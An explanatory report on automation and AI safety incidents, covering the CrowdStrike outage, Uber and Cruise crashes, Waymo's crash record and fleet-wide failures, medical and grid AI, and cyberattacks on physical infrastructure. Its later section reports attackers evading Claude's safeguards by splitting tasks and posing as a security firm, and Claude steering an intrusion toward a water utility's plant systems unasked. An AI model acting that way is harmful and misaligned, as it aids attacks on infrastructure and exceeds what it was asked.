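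CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a routine configuration update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather data on new attack techniques. The update called for 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) describes this mismatch as the most prominent of several shortcomings. When the software tried to read the missing input, it crashed Windows, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

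A faulty CrowdStrike file affected over 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). The file had passed an automatic check before release, and the company had sent it to customers everywhere at once. CrowdStrike soon withdrew it, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. About 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike then made the software check that an input exists before reading it, hired two outside firms to review its code, and began releasing such updates in stages.

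### Uber, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself at about 44 mph, approached a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's output as the car approached:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
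|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
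| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop, which would have taken 2.1 seconds at that speed. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber's engineers had written a rule that discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. The software therefore kept losing the record of her steady walk across the road. The engineers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian, although Uber trained its human operators to expect pedestrians to do this.

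Another rule delayed emergency braking by one second so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. Uber expected the operator to take over during that second but did not alert her when it began. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid the crash within its braking limit, and its designers had not let it brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

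The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, allowing it to run more cars. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, removed the braking delay, began keeping the tracking history of reclassified objects, and lowered its top test speed to 25 mph.

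### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of one of them. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering firm Exponent, into a detailed timeline. Its main events were:

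| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk; robotaxi is at 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −7.7 | Software predicts that she will cross the robotaxi's lane |
| −5.3 | She leaves that lane; robotaxi is at 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of pedestrian and Nissan meet, but software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
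| −2.0 | Software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; immediate braking would avoid contact |
| −0.25 | Software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph; software records a side impact |
| +1.78 | Robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| +1.83 | Robotaxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| +5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
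| +8.8 | Robotaxi comes to rest |

The robotaxi accelerated toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk because its machine-learned model correctly predicted that she would clear the lane before it arrived. But the extra speed left less time to react when something else went wrong, and Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Testers who scored only the accuracy of the prediction would have marked it as a success.

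The robotaxi then dragged her for about 20 feet. Its designers had programmed it to move out of traffic after some crashes, and the software had misclassified this one, partly because the car's body hid her from the lidar. A camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The car began the manoeuvre a twentieth of a second after it halted, and remote staff connected within five seconds, too late to stop it. A bystander called the emergency services. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

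Cruise then made the consequences worse for itself by not volunteering information about the dragging to the state or federal regulator and by leaving it out of a required report. More than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company met regulators the next day. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

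### Recurring causes

Few of the engineers set out to rely on a single safeguard. Uber came to do so gradually. It switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because Volvo's radar and its own could interfere with each other, delayed its own system's braking because of false alarms, and removed the second operator because a new tablet had simplified the work. These changes left one person to catch every error. Boeing could have seen from its own records that relying on a single sensor was risky. The records showed 25 stall alarms during or shortly after take-off on 737s in 17 years, mostly caused by failures of this type of sensor. That is only about one per ten million flight hours, but more than one a year across the fleet.

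In several cases the last safeguard was a person who could not tell what the machine was doing. FirstEnergy's operators had too little information. On the Lion Air flight, one bad sensor set off a stall alarm and several other warnings at once, which gave the pilots too much information, and none of the warnings was about MCAS. Air traffic controllers also gave them eight heading changes after the pilots reported a control problem. Uber's operator had a clear view of the road but was not looking at it.

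The Uber operator's inattention was partly a predictable effect of automation. The NTSB cites studies that found automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works, in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so each improvement in a learned component makes its human backup less reliable. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. These alerts help with attention, but they would not have helped at Cruise, where the remote staff were watching and the car did not wait for them.

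Warning signs preceded several of these accidents, so they were less surprising than Perrow's normal-accident theory might suggest. A Lion Air crew had survived the same fault the night before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it seldom checked the videos. Someone in each company received the warnings, but no one stopped operations, partly because reports were incomplete. A maintenance engineer in Jakarta would have had a much better chance of finding the fault from a report that the crew had switched off the tail motor than from one about disagreeing speed indicators.

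The CrowdStrike outage differs from the other cases because so many machines failed at once. Every Therac-25 carried the same software, but an overdose required a particular sequence of events, so the accidents happened one at a time over 19 months. CrowdStrike's flaw was also already present in the software on customers' computers, but the file released on 19 July triggered it on millions of them within hours. A faulty update to a learned model could do similar harm if a company installed it everywhere at once. Releasing updates in stages takes little effort and protects against this if the fault is detected before the next stage. Crashes are obvious immediately, but a slight decline in a car's ability to track pedestrians may take months to detect.

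### Hindsight, selection and what carries over

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The Lion Air captain who continued to Jakarta was following checklists that did not tell the crew to land. One way to correct for hindsight is to compare other crews who faced a similar problem. Boeing's records included 27 cases of stall alarms around take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018. The crew turned back in 18 of them, diverted in three and flew on in five, including the Lion Air flight, so continuing was unusual but not unheard of. Cruise's staff made the opposite mistake, treating an accident as less foreseeable than it was, when they called the pedestrian's path an "insane hypothetical". Although the exact sequence was improbable, people do end up unexpectedly in front of cars.

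The cause identified also depends on who investigates. Ethiopian investigators focused on MCAS alone, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and the French agency BEA (2023) agreed about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew. These positions are compatible. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that oversees grid reliability, rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blamed decisions by people and organisations. This helps prevent the next blackout, but an explanation that considers only people can miss a design that makes human error almost certain.

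Published investigations are also a skewed sample. Leveson and Turner point out that fear of liability or lost business keeps the details of many serious engineering mistakes hidden. No agency officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and Cruise paid for the main reports on its crash. Koopman advises readers to assume that those reports show the company in the best possible light. Smith (2024) adds that the law firm that wrote one of them also had General Motors as a client, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Investigators also don't write reports about crashes that automation prevented, so only fleet statistics can show how often systems fail.

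Some lessons from conventional software also apply to learned components. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors, since most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, such as ones that leave out a situation. Uber made this kind of mistake when it failed to plan for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise robotaxi, which fits Leveson's argument that accidents can happen when every part works as specified. Independent backups, honest reporting and staged updates would help with both conventional software and learned components.

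Methods of diagnosis and repair carry over less well from conventional software to machine learning. CrowdStrike's engineers could find the faulty read, add a check and test that the check works. Uber's log shows when the classification changed from vehicle to bicycle, but not why, and retraining the classifier might have corrected the error in this scene but created one in another. Uber reported a simulation in which newer software braked more than four seconds before the original impact, but this evidence is weakened because the engineers already knew which crash they had to avoid.

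Volvo's factory-fitted braking, which Uber had switched off, may have been the better safeguard because it did not depend on Uber's software being right. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But when a British research centre restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed track, the car also either stopped in time or hit the dummy much more slowly.

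## Operating records of AI in vehicles, hospitals and power grids

Driverless taxis have one of the most detailed public safety records of any AI that controls dangerous equipment. Regulators require companies to report crashes, and the largest operator also publishes its mileage. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but on several occasions many of them have made the same mistake within hours or days of each other. Much less information is public about AI in hospitals and power grids.

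### Crash rates of driverless cars

Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, runs most of the driverless taxis in the United States. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's public safety data. The table compares their crash rates on ordinary streets with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
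|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. A fleet that averaged nine such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had only three by chance, but nine would still be about 85% below the benchmark. The count could also rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this row only after obtaining the police report.

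The injury figure has changed little as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 comparison of crash types, cites an earlier Waymo study that found an 80% reduction over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the newest data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this type, against 404 expected. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169 expected), which a car cannot always avoid when the driver behind is at fault.

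Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in a bad place. One Waymo took a freeway ramp by mistake and stopped in a traffic lane just past the ramp. Four vehicles got around the Waymo safely, but the driver of a fifth hit a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo wrote the crash reports used in the review, so they may favour the company.

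Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At least one person has died in a crash involving them. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles.

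### How researchers build the human benchmark

Comparing the two crash rates is difficult because companies must report minor scrapes that most people would never mention to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, but Waymo's advantage would shrink only from 82% to about 74%.

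Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. A company's records count each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing them with the national rate of crashes makes the company look almost twice as bad as it is.

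The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of crashes involving driverless cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

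IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the result is based on 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, up to the end of 2024. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

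Critics also point to differences in how people and robotaxis drive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the IIHS study period included no driverless freeway trips, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injuries. Human averages include drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Insurance data suggest that the age of the cars explains little of the difference, because over 25 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

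None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result. Waymo's injury rate would equal that of human drivers only if the benchmark were more than five times too high. But the result applies only to Waymo. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

### When a whole fleet makes the same mistake

Waymo's cars run closely related software and depend on the same remote staff, so a single failure can affect many cars at once. Such a failure may barely change the average crash rate, either because it is rare or because it causes no crashes.

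On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The company paused the service and resumed it a day later.

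CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that cars stopped in intersections in 63 cases and that the mobile network also failed, cutting some cars off from remote staff. Waymo told the hearing that about 70 of these workers are on duty at any time for its entire fleet, which Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put at more than 2,500 cars.

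Such a system can work well for years and then fail when many cars ask for help at once. If each of 2,500 cars needed one minute of help per hour, an average of 42 workers would be busy, so 70 would be enough. If a power cut made 500 of those cars ask for a minute of help every five minutes, those cars alone would keep 100 workers busy, and the queue would grow until the power came back.

Crash statistics include the stalled cars only if they were in a collision, but the cars could still have led to deaths. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) quotes a city supervisor as saying that the cars hindered emergency vehicles trying to reach the burning substation. City officials struggled to contact Waymo until the mayor called personally. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to move them in a particular order,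 which is hard if the company's system treats each car separately.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts. Koopman told reporters that regulators should also demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. In July 2026 San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide rules after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on Independence Day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

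A software update that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025 caused a different kind of fleet-wide failure. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how they predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove past while its stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, lists 3,067 affected vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. Police issued 12 citations, and no car hit anyone. Waymo corrected the software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

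According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 16 million miles in the two months before the correction was complete. Twelve citations over that distance look rare, but the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally would be a more useful measure. The filing does not give the number of stopped buses they met, which is needed to calculate that share.

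The problem continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

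Roadworks have caused similar trouble. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymos drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway trips, updated 3,871 vehicles and began resuming the trips on 25 June. In November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered another closed construction zone. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo noted that nobody was hurt. The company had also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

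These recalls limit what the 271 million miles can show about safety. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes for statistical comparison. An excellent average is therefore weak evidence that a recent update introduced no faults. The comparison also excludes the freeway failures, because it covers only ordinary streets.

### Hospitals

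Medical AI mostly advises, and most of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised help doctors read scans. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) checked 950 of them against recall records. Sixty devices, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls cover only faults that someone noticed. If the software and the doctor both miss a small tumour, the patient may learn of it a year later, and perhaps nobody will check what the software reported.

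An AI model's performance in hospitals can fall well short of its developer's figures. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

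At the alert level used in an independent test, Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient who had the condition, and nurses who receive that many false alarms may stop responding to any alerts. Many hospitals had installed the model before this test was published. Epic later revised it, so these numbers do not describe the version hospitals use today.

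### Power grids

Grid operators have used machine learning mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. In 2019, Google and DeepMind reported that a neural network predicting wind output 36 hours ahead had made the electricity from their wind farms about 20% more valuable. Other models detect failing equipment or branches growing near power lines. In these uses, staff or conventional software still decide which power stations run. If a forecast is wrong, operators can call on reserve capacity, which they keep because forecasts were often wrong before AI too. It is harder to guard against a tool that wrongly indicates normal conditions, as FirstEnergy's silent alarm program did in 2003.

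Direct control is less common and easiest to find at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder software trades electricity and controls when large batteries charge and discharge. A trading error at one battery does little harm. The larger danger is that many batteries using the same software might respond at once to the same faulty price or forecast, much as Waymo's cars all sent requests for help at once. The protective relays that disconnect a damaged line within a fraction of a second generally follow fixed rules.

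There is very little public data on failures of AI in power grids. US utilities must report major disturbances to the Department of Energy, but the reporting form lists causes such as weather, equipment failure and attack, and has no category for machine-learning models. Utilities might therefore report a blackout that began with a model's bad forecast as a shortage of generation.

### What incident databases leave out

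Several databases collect reports of AI failures, and what each contains depends on who has a reason to report. NHTSA's list comes from companies that face penalties for leaving out a crash, but the IIHS researchers still had to remove hundreds of duplicate records. They then removed about a quarter of the rest, including reports where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough for a person to report. They also warned that reading every report by hand will not be feasible as fleets grow.

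The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies largely on news stories that people submit. It covers many kinds of AI, but it favours failures that attract attention. A robotaxi blocking a fire engine is more likely to make the news than a hospital model that performs slightly worse after a software change.

Judging whether a technology is becoming safer requires an incident rate, because the number of incidents can rise simply with use. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per mile has been falling, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Few databases collect the figures needed to calculate a rate, such as miles driven, scans read or school buses encountered.

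Researchers who choose their own denominator can easily pick one that does not match the incidents they count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by the miles that companies reported in California, and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. The incidents came from several states, but the 23.4 million miles came only from California. Waymo alone drove about twice that distance without a driver over roughly the same years. The rate is also hard to compare with the paper's figure for human drivers, 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the incidents include near misses and the human figure counts crashes, not crashed vehicles. The paper advises caution, and it found no statistically significant trend in either the number of incidents or the rate.

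Reports on medical devices have the same weakness. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. But the agency warns against calculating rates from these reports, because many events go unreported and nobody records how often each device is used. Companies may also withhold the numbers they have. At a state hearing on the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's lawyer said the number of cars that had stalled while waiting for confirmation was a trade secret.

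IIHS wants a single national system that records automated vehicles' crashes and miles driven. Researchers could then compare companies, but they would still miss events like the power cut unless the system also recorded stoppages and how long each one blocked the road.

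## Recorded cyber attacks on physical systems, with and without AI

Cyber attacks destroyed industrial machines and cut off electricity years before language models could write useful code. AI has since helped attackers with several intrusions, including one at a Mexican water utility. But as of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that it has helped anyone cause physical damage. Attacks in 2026 disrupted American water systems, a British power plant and supermarket freezers across Europe, but investigators have not established whether the attackers used AI in any of them.

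### Six attacks that needed little or no AI

| Attack | Target | Effect and duration | Cost | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 | Uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | Broke about 1,000 centrifuges over several months | No official figure | Code acted only on equipment arranged as at Natanz; Iran replaced the machines |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three regional electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | No official figure | Crews closed breakers by hand |
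| Ukraine, December 2016 | One substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's demand went unmet for roughly an hour | No official figure | Staff took manual control; attackers made mistakes |
| Triton, 2017 | Protection system of a Saudi petrochemical plant | Two unplanned shutdowns | No official figure | Safety controllers detected an inconsistency and stopped the plant |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukrainian businesses, then companies worldwide | Disrupted ports, deliveries and drug production for days or weeks | Over $10 billion, by a White House estimate | Companies rebuilt their networks from surviving copies |
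| Poland, December 2025 | Over 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant, a manufacturer | Grid operators lost contact with the farms; no loss of power or heat | No official figure | Farms could run without the connection; security software protected the heat plant |

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* reports that the United States and Israel developed it, though neither government has officially admitted this. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. It reached about 100,000 computers, but on nearly all of them it did no harm to the attached equipment. Its designers had to know in detail how the equipment at Natanz was arranged and which speeds would damage the rotors.

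The attackers behind the 2015 Ukrainian outage spent at least six months inside the distributors' networks. They then opened breakers through the distributors' control screens while staff watched, and disabled equipment that staff needed to close the breakers remotely, so crews had to drive to the substations. The 2016 attack was more advanced, because its software could operate breakers without a person at the screen, but the outage was shorter. Researchers later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, so that restoring the power might damage equipment, but had made errors.

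Triton could have killed people because it targeted the system that prevents fires, explosions and gas leaks. With that system compromised, the plant would have been unprotected against a later fault or a second attack on its normal controls. Instead, the altered program failed a check between redundant processors in the safety controllers, which shut the plant down. Staff restarted the plant and discovered the intruders only after another shutdown two months later.

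NotPetya is the only one of the six with a large published cost, although it contained nothing designed for industrial equipment. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to popular accounting software and then spread abroad, making computers unusable. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and the attack disrupted 17 of its 76 port terminals. Maersk rebuilt its network with the help of one server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it. As in the CrowdStrike outage, the harm was widespread because so many computers shared the same weakness.

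The Polish attack came during snowstorms. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that the attackers damaged controllers linking wind and solar farms to the grid operators, but the farms kept generating electricity. Security software blocked a program meant to wipe computers at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had written part of the wiping program used at the manufacturer. That would be a modest use of AI, since a program that overwrites files is easy to write.

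In all five attacks on control equipment, the attackers needed more than access to cause a long disruption. They also had to understand the equipment, avoid mistakes and stop staff from restoring it. Restoration may become easier to prevent if utilities lose the ability to run equipment by hand.

### Cases in which AI took part

Confidence about AI's role in an attack depends on what investigators could observe. An AI company can examine the requests that customers send to its models, and investigators sometimes recover an attacker's files. The speed or scale of an attack is much weaker evidence of AI use, because ordinary software can also repeat an action thousands of times.

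| Case | Evidence that AI took part | Effect on physical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | Strong: the AI company's own records | None reported |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Strong: more than 350 recovered files, mostly scripts that AI had written | None; login attempts failed |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Moderate: a statement by five US agencies, without the underlying evidence | None reported |
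| US water systems, July 2026 | Weak: later AI-written scripts targeted a similar kind of device | Flooding and loss of pressure in some places |
| British power plant, July 2026 | None published | Four-day shutdown |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Weak: the suspected attackers appear to use AI | Overheated freezers at about 700 stores, some fires |

So far, the attacks with the best evidence that AI was used have had no known physical effect. This may be partly because AI use is harder to detect when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, which leaves no records with an AI company.

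**The 2025 spying campaign.** In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a group had used its coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few attempts succeeded. The company had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*. The group got past the tool's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a legitimate security firm.

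Anthropic said that AI did 80–90% of the work, though the AI sometimes invented login details. The percentage is hard to interpret because a person who chooses the targets and decides when to steal data may perform only a few of the steps but make most of the decisions that matter. The campaign was also espionage, and copying files requires no knowledge of how a pump or furnace behaves. The campaign does show that AI can carry out much of an intrusion into office IT, where attackers often begin before they try to reach OT.

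**The Monterrey water utility.** In January 2026, an attacker tried to make that move from office IT to OT at the utility that supplies water and drainage to the Monterrey area in Mexico. The intrusion was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in OT security, to examine those from the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data and write reports in Spanish.

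The attacker asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the plant, identified it as a possible route to the equipment, and recommended it as a target. Nobody had asked Claude to look for industrial systems. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried many likely passwords. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that two rounds of attempts failed and the attacker then went back to stealing data. Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the control systems.

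Claude therefore supplied the knowledge that this server mattered, which the attacker seems to have lacked. But finding a way toward a plant is an early step. If the password had worked, the attacker would still have needed to learn what the server could change and whether the plant's operators or protection system would stop a harmful change. The files cannot show how well Claude would have handled those problems.

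On 19 August 2026, the US government warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by Siemens (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). According to the warning, the attackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, then got in through known flaws or logins that owners had never changed. The scripts resembled legitimate monitoring software and could both read and change a controller's data.

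The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring these sites and testing their methods to prepare for later disruption. The sectors they targeted most included energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing. The targeted models include controllers that run safety functions, which is a concern after Triton, but the list of models does not show that attackers got into any safety controller.

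The advisory names no attacker, gives no number of victims and reports no damage. It also does not explain how the agencies know that AI generated the scripts. They may have intelligence that they cannot publish, and five agencies signed the statement, so it deserves more weight than one company's guess. But outsiders cannot check how much of the work AI did. "AI-generated" could describe a script that a model wrote from scratch or one that a skilled programmer wrote and then tidied up with a model.

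### Attacks in which AI's role is unproven

**American water systems.** The first known attack in a wave against US water systems came in Minnesota on 26 July 2026. The wave reached at least a dozen states and more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Attackers targeted more than 100 water and wastewater facilities in July, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb, which cites NBC in *Ιρανικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις κατά κρίσιμων υποδομών των ΗΠΑ*.

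Some places flooded or lost water pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water. At least one utility restored service within hours. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that operators limited the harm by running equipment manually and that some of the equipment had no password. US officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, which had been at war with the United States since February.

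The link between the water attacks and AI is indirect. The scripts in the August advisory targeted a type of device that played a key role in those attacks (Sabin, 2026, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*), and the advisory appears to extend the campaign beyond water (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). If the same people were responsible, they may have used AI in July too. But the advisory does not attribute the scripts to anyone, and the shared device type is weak evidence because these controllers are common.

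**The British power plant.** Also in July, an attack stopped a small British power plant for four days. Stan (2026) reports in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* that the government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not say who was responsible. The Telegraph, which broke the story, blamed hackers linked to Iran. The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, which runs only when demand is high. Many of Britain's peaker plants run for only a few hours a week, so this one may have lost very little generation during the four days.

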